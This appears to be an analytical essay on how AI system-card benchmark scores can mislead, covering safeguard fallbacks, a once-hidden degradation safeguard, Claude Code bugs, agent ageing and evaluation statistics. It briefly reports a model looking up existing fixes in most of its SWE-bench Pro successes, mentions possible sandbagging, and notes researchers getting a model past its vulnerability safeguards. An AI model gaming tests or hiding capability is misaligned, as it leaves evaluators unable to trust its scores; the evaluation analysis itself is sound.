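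Leaving out the blocked tasks doesn't fully solve this problem, because the remaining tasks are a different mix. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, the testers reported that the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 17.6% on these diverted tasks and 22.8% on the rest, which could mean that Opus 4.8 is weaker or that the diverted tasks were harder. These figures imply a combined rate of 21.0%, but the published rate is 22.0%, so the testers must have counted or weighted some tasks differently.

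When Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, the switch sometimes happened in the middle of a task. Testers who did not search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. A chart in the same article shows a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, which tests rebuilding programs from scratch, so an outside score there may mostly have measured the older model.

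Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers from Opus 4.8, which occurred in about 8% of its tasks, and still ranked Fable 5 first. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by four points. This is the clearest outside evidence that Fable 5 was an improvement for general work, because Opus 4.8's answers could not by themselves have raised the score above Opus 4.8's own.

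Fable 5 has no verified ARC-AGI score because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, declined to run its verified evaluation. Anthropic insisted on keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions. The missing score therefore does not reflect the model's ability.

Anthropic could have covered most of this in the card. The classifiers existed at launch, and the company ran some tests with them and others without, labelling each one. If it had reported two scores for each science benchmark, one of them counting blocked requests as failures, API customers would have known what to expect.

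### Hidden limits on AI development

The classifiers for frontier AI development originally worked differently from the others. In the first version of the card, quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness by methods such as changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training, so Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. According to WhyOps' *Claude Fable 5 controversy*, the card described the restriction as "not visible to the user".

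Anthropic therefore disclosed in the system card that it would deliberately make some answers worse, but it did not identify those answers, so users could not tell when they received one. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*.

ModemGuides' *Claude Fable 5's Silent Safeguards* reports that Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible on Wednesday evening, the day after the launch, and apologised on Thursday morning. The card's changelog is dated the same Thursday, 11 June. Under the revised rule, a request about building frontier AI gets the same treatment as one about biology, which is a visible fallback to an Opus model or, in the API, a refusal with a reason.

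The changelog clearly identifies what Anthropic edited but explains the reasons poorly. It lists each affected section and states that the safeguard's behaviour has changed, but omits that the safeguard's first version worked without notice. Anthropic kept a discussion of that version in section 7.6, on the model's welfare, where few readers would look for it.

Anthropic's reason for the limits did not change. It explains in section 1.5 that it worries about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models, but relying on that rule alone would most benefit the companies most willing to break it. Anthropic says the classifiers narrowly target work such as designing AI chips or the systems for large training runs, and should not affect most AI research.

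*Behold Mythos!* compares the policy to Microsoft forbidding customers to write rival software on Windows. Anthropic gives that criticism some support by calling the limits "competitive use safeguards" in the title of section 7.6. Safety and commercial interest both favor the limits, and readers cannot tell from the card how much each one counted.

Neither reason required hiding which answers the safeguard had affected. The software engineer Osmani accepted Anthropic's argument that publishing how the safeguard worked could help people attack it, but asked for some sign that a request had been handled differently, such as a line in the system card or a simple signal. Such a notice reveals very little about the safeguard's workings, and Anthropic adopted one almost immediately.

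The hidden version could also have misled testers. It affected very little traffic, but that traffic came from AI researchers, who are unusually likely to run tests. On a benchmark of AI engineering, they would have seen a lower score with no refusal or log entry to explain it. They might reasonably have concluded that the model was worse at this work than its predecessor, or even that it was sandbagging.

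### A stricter classifier in July and a looser one in August

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

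Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says it also flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks" and passes them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 already blocked a range of probably harmless requests to avoid missing dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this range a safety margin, and it was much larger than for any earlier model.

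Fable 5 was probably a somewhat worse product for programmers in July than in June. Anthropic did not publish the rate of false alarms before or after the change, so it is unclear how much worse.

This gap makes it hard to judge claims that the model's benchmark scores fell sharply after its return. The fall from 93% to 56% on GPQA Diamond cannot support them, because Vals AI measured it before the suspension and it came entirely from the counting rule. A real fall on coding tests in July is plausible where testers counted blocked requests as failures. But Anthropic described no change to the model itself, so a fair test would rerun the June tasks and report separate scores for those that Fable 5 completed without help. If those scores held steady, the new classifier would be the likely cause of any overall fall.

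On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a narrower biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Users could now get Fable 5's help with understanding symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still triggered a fallback, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

By then the fallback model was Opus 5, and users whose requests went to it got better answers than in June. Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score with refusals counted as failures would presumably have risen a good deal too, but neither gain would come from an improvement in Fable 5 itself.

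Anthropic anticipated part of this in the card, where it promised to make the classifiers more precise and described the fallback model as the most recent Opus, so the switch to Opus 5 needed no correction. It could not have included the July or August rates, which did not exist yet. Anthropic announced both changes in blog posts, but the card as revised on 11 June was out of date within three weeks. Adding a dated line with a link to each post would have fixed this.

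### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three unrelated changes. These changes also affected the company's Cowork product and its toolkit for building agents.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | How Anthropic found it |
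|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Customers objected |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | User reports, then more than a week of investigation |
| System prompt that limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Removing prompt lines and rerunning a wider set of tests |

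The first change was a deliberate tradeoff between quality and speed. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, so Anthropic made it the default and explained the change in a message inside the product. Users noticed the worse results, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The default evidently matters far more than the availability of other settings, so developers have reason to report benchmark scores at the default level as well as the highest one.

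The second was a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. To save money, Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the code cleared it again on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had acted, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The error probably also used up customers' allowances faster, because each request needed more fresh processing.

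The bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to notice inside the company. When Anthropic later tested code review on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code it needed, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic introduced the third fault on the day it launched Opus 4.7. The new model tended to be wordy, so the company added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic investigated with a broader set of tests. The instruction lowered scores on one of them by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it.

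InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the faults' symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. At first Anthropic could not distinguish the reports from the usual complaints, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) concludes that the complaints about quality were correct and that the harness caused the problems, not the models.

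This is Anthropic's diagnosis of its own product, and outsiders can check only parts of it. The company reports a measured effect only for the third fault, from a single test. It gives no figure for the bug, which may well have been the most damaging fault for the people it affected. Still, the account seems unlikely to be invented, because it gives exact dates and admits embarrassing errors.

*Two Red Bars* had warned that an old model may get worse just before its successor arrives, which would make the new one look better. Something similar happened with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 ran at lower effort in Claude Code for most of the six weeks before Opus 4.7 launched on 16 April, and Opus 4.7 then arrived with a default of "xhigh", a step above the older model's restored setting. A programmer who compared Opus 4.7 with memories of using Opus 4.6 in March would have overestimated how much the model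 itself had improved. Anthropic says that it never degrades its models intentionally, and the timing supports this, because a company trying to make Opus 4.7 look good would be unlikely to repair Opus 4.6 a week before the launch.

No launch card could have reported the first two faults, because Opus 4.6 came out in February and the changes followed in March. The third fault came from length limits that Anthropic had written before it released Opus 4.7. It could have mentioned them in the card, but it didn't yet know that they did any harm. It might have found out sooner by running the card's coding benchmarks in the version of Claude Code that customers would receive.

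Anthropic has promised to have more staff use the public version, to run a broad set of tests on each model after every change to the system prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually. It will also explain product decisions on a social media account and on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anthropic does not mention system cards in these plans, so a customer who reads only system cards will probably miss the next fault of this kind too.

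### Agents that get worse with use

The widely repeated figure of a 15% fall in test pass rates after an upgrade to Opus 4.7 comes from *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers were studying a different problem, the decline of agents over many sessions as they summarise old work, accumulate similar notes and fail to update facts. They call this ageing and built a set of tests, AgingBench, to measure it.

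In the relevant test, an agent builds a small note-taking program over ten blocks of work. The requirements change during the work, and near the end the agent has to move the stored notes from separate files into a database. Automated tests then check the code. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.82 on these tests, Opus 4.7 scored 0.67, and the small Haiku 4.5 scored highest at 0.89.

The difference between 0.82 and 0.67 is 15 percentage points, or 18% of the higher score. It doesn't measure the effect of upgrading mid-project, because each model worked alone from start to finish. Sonnet 4.6 is also the wrong baseline, since it belongs to a cheaper line. Zhu and colleagues made the proper comparison in an appendix by running Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on matched versions of the task. They also tested Opus 4.7 with a stricter system prompt that required it to read its saved files at least twice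 before answering a question.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 with stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tests | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Recall of earlier facts | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy of saved files | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Error in running totals (lower is better) | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.00 |

Opus 4.7 scored 22 points lower than its real predecessor on the code tests, a larger drop than the one people quote. The stricter prompt more than reversed the drop in recall, so that part of the decline came from how the model used its notes, and a change to the harness could fix it. On code, the prompt recovered only five of the 22 points. Zhu and colleagues found that the code failures were concentrated in the last sessions, after the move to the database, when rereading the notes could not fix code the agent had already written badly.

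This is decent evidence of a real drop on one kind of task, but it comes from a few runs of a single artificial project, and each model's score varied by several points between runs. Claude Code may also have contributed to the drop. Zhu and colleagues used a single version with updates switched off, and if that version dated from 16 to 20 April, every run would have included the faulty length limits. Those limits caused a 3% drop on one of Anthropic's tests, so they could explain some of the 22-point gap, but probably not all of it.

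The study's main finding concerns models that have not been upgraded. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o keep a summary of technical reports and later asked it for specific figures. After eight sessions, it scored 0.73 when told to preserve every number, date and name in the summary, and 0.18 when given a vague instruction to be brief. After 200 sessions, the scores were 0.12 and 0.06. The wording of one instruction initially made a larger difference than most upgrades do, but nearly all of that difference disappeared with long use.

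Users may not notice this kind of decline. In a test with a simulated personal assistant, agents almost never broke the user's rules outright, but they gradually lost the exact amounts and names behind those rules and still answered confidently with wrong figures.

A card's benchmarks mostly start from an empty memory, so they would miss this. Developers can't predict every customer's notes and summaries, but they could run a standard test of prolonged use on the new model and its predecessor before launch. One inexpensive option is Zhu and colleagues' reduced version of AgingBench, which takes about half an hour and costs less than $5 per run with a small model.

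## Telling a real drop from noise or a changed test

Benchmark scores vary even when neither the model nor the test has changed. Readers can use a short formula to estimate how much variation to expect in most of a system card's scores. No formula can correct for a changed test, so readers also need to know whether the developer ran both models with the same harness, computing resources and grading.

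### Standard errors

Because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks, a score is an estimate of the model's underlying skill, and its standard error (SE) is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for AI benchmarks. When a model attempts each of n tasks once and passes a share p of them:

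SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model passes 50 of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so the model's true pass rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 60%.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone, because both can be off. If the results are independent:

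SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

In a system card, though, both models usually attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard tasks, both scores suffer and the difference between them changes little. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the models task by task:

SE(paired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

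Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across the tasks. If r is 0.5 and the two standard errors are equal, the paired standard error equals that of a single score, which makes it about 30% smaller than if the results were independent. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this works as a rule of thumb on many benchmarks.

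Repeated attempts make a comparison more precise still. Some of the noise comes from the choice of questions, and some from the model giving different answers to the same question. Averaging over attempts reduces only the second kind, but Wang found that it was usually the larger part in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to pass a significance test with one attempt per problem and no pairing, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and many attempts.

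Readers of a card usually can't make a paired comparison, because they would need each model's result on every task. In 2024, Miller, of Anthropic, recommended that developers publish paired differences and their standard errors. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card shows 95% intervals in its charts for several image tests, but no intervals or standard errors in the Toolathlon table.

### The Toolathlon table

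In the text of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic mentions that the average pass rate on Toolathlon rose from 59.3% to 59.9%. It doesn't mention that the number of tasks solved on all three attempts fell from 57 to 52 out of 108 (52.8% to 48.1%).

Each of those two shares has a standard error of about 4.8 points, since √(0.528 × 0.472 / 108) is 0.048. If the shares are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 6.8 points. The fall of 4.6 points is only about two-thirds of that. If the models were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 9.

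A paired comparison would be more precise, but it couldn't make this fall significant. Even if the two models' results differed on only five tasks, and Opus 4.7 did better on all five, the probability of all five differences going the same way by chance would be 1 in 16, above the usual limit of 1 in 20. Any further disagreements would weaken the evidence.

The evidence for the rise is no stronger. The published percentages let readers work out how many tasks each model solved zero, one, two or three times.

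| Successful attempts | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 tasks | 35 tasks |
| One | 9 | 4 |
| Two | 6 | 17 |
| Three | 57 | 52 |

These counts give the 0.6-point rise a standard error of 6.2 points if the results are independent. Even if only these 108 tasks matter, variation between attempts gives the rise a standard error of about 1.9 points, three times its size. If the fall was left out of the text because of noise, there was equally good reason to leave out the rise.

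Opus 4.8 solved more tasks at least twice (69 against 63) but fewer all three times. That might suit a customer who can check the work and try again, though the data are too weak to support a choice between the models. The increase from 6 to 17 in tasks solved exactly twice seems to be stronger evidence of a difference, but it falls just short of significance after correcting for having singled it out from four rows. Without that correction, chance alone would produce a change that large only about once in 70 times.

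A larger test could settle the matter. For single attempts and independent results, Miller's sample-size formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p(A)(1 − p(A)) + p(B)(1 − p(B))) / d²

Here d is the true difference, the 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power). For a true fall of 5 points when scores are near 50%, n is roughly 1,600 tasks per model, about 15 times as many as Toolathlon has. Pairing would roughly halve that number under Wang's rule of thumb.

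| Tasks, one attempt each | SE of the difference | Fall needed for significance | True fall detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 6.8 points | 13 points | 19 points |
| 198 | 5.0 | 10 | 14 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 6 | 9 |
| 1,600 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5 |

These figures apply to independent results with pass rates near 50%. Scores near 0% or 100% vary less, so smaller differences are detectable there.

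According to Anthropic, roughly a quarter of Toolathlon's tasks are impossible to complete as published, so only about 80 tasks can show a difference between models. The benchmark's paper, *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), reports that the standard deviation of each model's pass rate over three runs ranged from 0.8 to 3.1 points. Anthropic followed the paper's protocol of averaging three trials but left out the standard deviation.

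### Forty benchmarks at once

If a developer releases a model exactly as good as its predecessor and tests both on 40 benchmarks, about 20 scores will fall by chance. When performance hasn't changed, a two-sided test at the 5% level flags 2.5% of scores as significant falls and another 2.5% as significant rises, so about one of the 40 will show a significant fall. The chance of at least one such fall is 64%.

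Even a model whose true score was one standard error higher on every benchmark would still score lower on about six of the 40.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 40 benchmarks, a drop has to exceed about 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96. This prevents most false alarms but misses many real drops, particularly on small benchmarks.

Comparing scores on related benchmarks is another check. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that 12 of the benchmarks were enough to approximate the models' ranking on each of the others. Since results overlap this much, a real loss of skill should usually lower several scores. If one score falls while scores on similar tests all rise, the fall is more likely to be due to chance or something peculiar to that test.

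### Averages of a few long runs

Each decision in a Vending-Bench 2 run depends on earlier ones, so the thousands of messages in each of the five runs don't count as separate observations. Miller found a milder form of this problem in DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

The standard error of an average of five runs is the standard deviation between runs divided by √5. Five runs also give a poor estimate of that standard deviation, so with five runs per model, the gap between the two averages must be 2.31 times its standard error to be significant, instead of 1.96. This means the averages must differ by about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs. A true difference must be about twice the standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected.

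Opus 4.8 earned $7,945 less than Opus 4.7 at the highest effort level and $2,184 less at Opus 4.8's default level. If Andon Labs ran each model five times per setting, the larger gap is statistically significant if the standard deviation was below about $5,400, and the smaller one only if it was below about $1,500. Anthropic doesn't report the standard deviation in the card, but one very bad run could easily explain the smaller gap.

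Results on long tasks are especially likely to vary between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on professional work across several business applications, and its repeated runs varied most on the tasks that used the most applications. An early choice changes the steps that follow, and longer tasks have more such choices. The best score from several runs can therefore be misleading. Opus and Qwen models both reached 0.80 in their best run of one expense-claim task, but Qwen did not do so reliably.

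### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the variation directly. They ran three models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, using two harnesses and two randomness settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing had changed between runs. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, so a developer needs about nine runs per model to detect a 2-point difference reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. These figures cover only the variation between attempts at the same 500 problems, not the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

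Repeated runs still differed when the models' randomness was set to zero, because of small numerical differences in the computing system. In one case, two runs produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning before one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first then looked in a single file and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the record.

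The same study shows that an average can hide poor reliability. One model solved 34.4% of problems on average and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues tested open-weight models much weaker than the latest ones, so their exact figures may not apply to a new Claude or GPT model. But Toolathlon results suggest that the gap persists in stronger models, since Opus 4.8 solved 73 tasks at least once but only 52 every time.

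Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three coding harnesses, using repeated runs as a control. On 45 hard software tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

Liu and Han also show that a statistically significant difference can disappear when runs are combined. With one DeepSeek model on a set of 445 tasks, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, one harness fell 3.4 points behind another, a significant gap even after correction for multiple tests. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A developer who published only the second run could have reported a difference that the first run did not support.

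### Computing resources

Agents install software and run programs while they work, so their scores also depend on the computer they use. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied the memory and processing power in six steps while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit on memory and processing power than with the strictest limit.

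Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes and barely changed the pass rate. Beyond that, they let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing several large software packages, and under strict limits they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others avoided this by writing the mathematics from scratch. Under strict limits, a new model could therefore score lower than its predecessor just because it installs larger packages.

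The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points in Anthropic's test of 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences under 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

Technical problems can also change which tasks a score covers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure difficulties. If the 23 missing problems were harder than average, a later model that attempted all 500 would probably score lower even if it were equally capable.

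### Harnesses

Studies disagree about how much the harness matters, partly because the effect depends on the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 9.5-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, between a standard harness (45.9%) and Claude Code (55.4%). Liu and Han found no harness that was consistently better across their seven models. But one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with a Qwen model and led another harness by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on a smaller set of tasks. It seems to have trailed with Qwen because answers hit a length limit and the harness did not ask the model to continue.

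Shi and colleagues ran each of their models in two harnesses, with three trials per task. The best and worst models were about 45 points apart after they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, and the best and worst harnesses were about 9 points apart. The choice of model matters more than the choice of harness when the models range from small and cheap to the most capable. But a new model and its predecessor are often only a few points apart, so a 9-point harness effect could easily hide or reverse the difference.

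Running both models in the same harness removes most, but not all, of this problem. According to *Beyond the Model* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13.6 points higher in the OpenHands harness than in a much simpler one, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 5.5 points higher. The measured improvement from the older model to the newer one was therefore about 8 points smaller in OpenHands. If the true improvement had been small, one harness could have shown a rise and the other a fall.

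Toolathlon also shows why scores from different setups shouldn't be compared directly. Opus 4.7 has an average pass rate of 52.8% on the public leaderboard, compared with 59.3% in Anthropic's test. Anthropic explains that using fixed copies of live data adds about 3 points and that the leaderboard did not use the highest effort level. Comparing Opus 4.8's 59.9% with the leaderboard figure for Opus 4.7 would show a gain of about 7 points instead of 0.6.

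### Graders and faulty tasks

A grading program can create an apparent drop in performance without any sign of a fault. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) re-examined results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a respected public comparison of AI agents. On 41 airline customer-service tasks, a general-purpose harness trailed a specialised one by 13 points across nine models. The test grades a conversation only if it formally ends, and the general-purpose harness often stopped before that happened. The test graded only 51% of that harness's conversations, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures.

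When Liu graded the missing conversations under the same rule, the general harness's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but had not changed the archived scores by early November 2026. The same error could lower a new model's score if it ends its conversations differently from its predecessor, even if it solves as many problems.

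Regrading old answers can also mislead. Liu applied the revised criteria of another customer-service benchmark to 800 saved conversations. The verdict changed in 77, and the changes in models' scores ranged from a 7-point fall to a 2.5-point rise. In a separate set of telecom tasks, a fault in the regrading program cut four scores by 59 to 82 points without producing an error message.

Many benchmarks use an AI model as the grader. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as graders and found that the choice shifted scores by about 11.5 points but left the ranking of the agents unchanged. A developer who changes the grader therefore needs to regrade the predecessor too. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic regraded the predecessor on two image tests after it stopped showing the grader the model's reasoning, and found that the change had a negligible effect.

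Faulty tasks are also common. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined failures on five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. A broken task that fails every model only makes real differences look smaller, but one that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format can penalise a new model for a harmless change of style.

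A score can also fall because a tightened test no longer rewards cheating. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, found that Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor hid that information and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor competes with Anthropic, but its own model's score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. A developer that tightened the test and compared its new model with the predecessor's old score could see an apparent drop of 14 points or more.

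### When a drop needs an explanation

A fixed limit, such as 3 points, is a poor way to tell a real drop from noise. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran one small model ten times on 150 mathematics problems without changing anything between runs. Ten of the 45 pairs of runs differed by 3 points or more, but a paired test found no significant differences. On a benchmark with thousands of tasks, a drop of less than 3 points can be real.

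A better threshold is two standard errors of the paired difference. When a model's underlying performance has not changed, a fall at least that large occurs by chance on about 2% of benchmarks, or roughly one in a card that reports 40. Investigating about one false alarm per release would be little extra work for the developer, and the card could explain it in one sentence saying that a repeat run did not reproduce the fall. Requiring 3.2 standard errors would avoid most false alarms, but on a 500-task benchmark with scores near 50%, it would raise the threshold from about 4.5 points to about 7.

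Ordinary standard errors can be too small because they leave out uncertainty from the choice of prompt and grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding questions does not reduce this uncertainty. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the first paper found that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. It is therefore reasonable to also require a fall of at least 3 points on agentic tests run under different or undocumented conditions. A developer who ran both models under matched conditions needs this allowance less.

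The rule needs an exception for small or very variable tests, because a serious loss on them can be smaller than two standard errors. Developers should explain any fall of at least 10 points, or at least a fifth of the predecessor's score, even if chance could account for it. These thresholds are judgement calls, but customers would probably want to know about losses of that size.

The table applies the rule to drops from earlier sections. It uses standard errors for independent results, because the per-task results are not public.

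| Drop | Size | Two standard errors | Explanation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.8 | 0.6 points | 4.8 points | No |
| CharXiv Reasoning, Opus 4.8 | 0.8 points | 3.5 points | No |
| Toolathlon, all three attempts, Opus 4.8 | 4.6 points | 13.6 points | No |
| BrowseComp, Opus 4.7 | 4.4 points | 3.1 points | Yes |
| Vending-Bench 2 at high effort, Opus 4.8 | 27% | Unknown | Yes, because of its size |

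Wang's rule of thumb for paired results would give the same answers. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, enough for its 4.4-point fall to pass the threshold and be hard to attribute to chance. If Anthropic changed its method between the two models, that would explain the fall.

### "Within noise" and silence

Developers can reasonably object to discussing every drop, because if about half the scores fall when nothing has changed, commenting on all of them would bury the important ones and alarm readers for no reason. But a card can leave small drops unexplained and still print both scores with their standard errors, which takes up very little space.

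The argument also has to apply to rises. In the Toolathlon text, Anthropic writes that Opus 4.8 is "improving on" its predecessor by 0.6 points, about a tenth of a standard error. A developer could mention both rises and drops this small, or neither. If it mentions only the rises, readers will see steady progress even when the results are pure noise.

"Within noise" also doesn't mean that performance stayed the same. The Toolathlon interval includes a fall of 18 points, which would be serious for a customer who needs reliable work. To rule out an important drop, a developer has to choose the largest acceptable fall in advance and show that the interval excludes any larger one. Liu and Han did something similar with 445 tasks, and could exclude differences of more than 5 points in eight of 12 harness comparisons. Anthropic's published figures, based on 108 tasks and three attempts, cannot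 exclude a fall of that size.

The developer can also reduce the noise by repeating the test. In one of Miller's examples, having each model answer 198 questions ten times each instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repetition cannot make up for having too few tasks, and repeating a year-long business simulation dozens of times may cost too much. But a developer who has seen a worrying fall and can afford to repeat the test has little excuse for not checking whether the fall is real.

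Publishing each model's result on every task would take developers almost no extra work, because they already have the data. They could list passes and failures by task number without revealing any questions or answers. Outsiders could then run the paired comparison themselves with existing software, such as the Python library described in *evalci* (2026), which also corrects for testing many models on many benchmarks.

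## Why a fall in ability can matter for safety

Because developers write system cards mainly to justify a release, there are good arguments for leaving most drops in ability out of them.

### The case for leaving drops out

A weaker model can usually do less harm. It gives less help to someone building a weapon or breaking into a network, and its own misbehavior is less likely to succeed. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic supports its finding of low catastrophic risk partly by noting that the model is less capable than Mythos Preview. On this view, a fall in ability either improves safety or doesn't affect it.

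Another objection is that cards are already hundreds of pages long, and each page about a minor drop makes the pages about prompt injection or biological weapons harder to find.

Customers can also test a new model on their own work, because no benchmark in a system card could show how well their prompts will work with it. In the launch post for Opus 4.7, Anthropic warned that the model follows instructions more literally than Opus 4.6, so old prompts can give unexpected results. It advised customers to adjust their prompts and measure token use on real traffic.

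Finally, if a developer announces that its agent has become easier to defraud, fraudsters learn which agent to target, and an account of what the developer removed from training may interest competitors. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that the alignment section of that model's card left out some details, and suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to avoid guiding misuse.

Concerns about length and misuse justify keeping an entry short. Anthropic already publishes the success rates of prompt-injection attacks, which are more useful to an attacker than an agent's balance in a vending test. Customers' own tests work well for everyday tasks but poorly for rare ones. For example, a company whose suppliers are all honest would have to simulate dishonest ones to discover that its agent had become easier to cheat.

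The argument that weaker models are safer is the most serious of the four, but it assumes that a lower score means a less dangerous model, which is not always true.

### Low scores that underestimate a model

OpenAI tests its models on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory knowledge needed to create a biological threat. GPT-6 Astra answered 63.33% correctly, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. It had refused many of the questions or answered them only in part for safety reasons. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct, the score rose to 90.00%.

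Astra answered 38 questions correctly and held back on another 16. Its true ability and the warning level both lie somewhere between the two scores. OpenAI sensibly goes by the higher score and treats the model as High risk in biology.

Refusals also make it hard to compare versions. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so its unadjusted score could fall even if it knew more. The adjusted score can rise even if a model knows no more, because a model that refused every question would get 100%. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in its reported scores mostly to safety training. Readers therefore need both scores for each model they compare.

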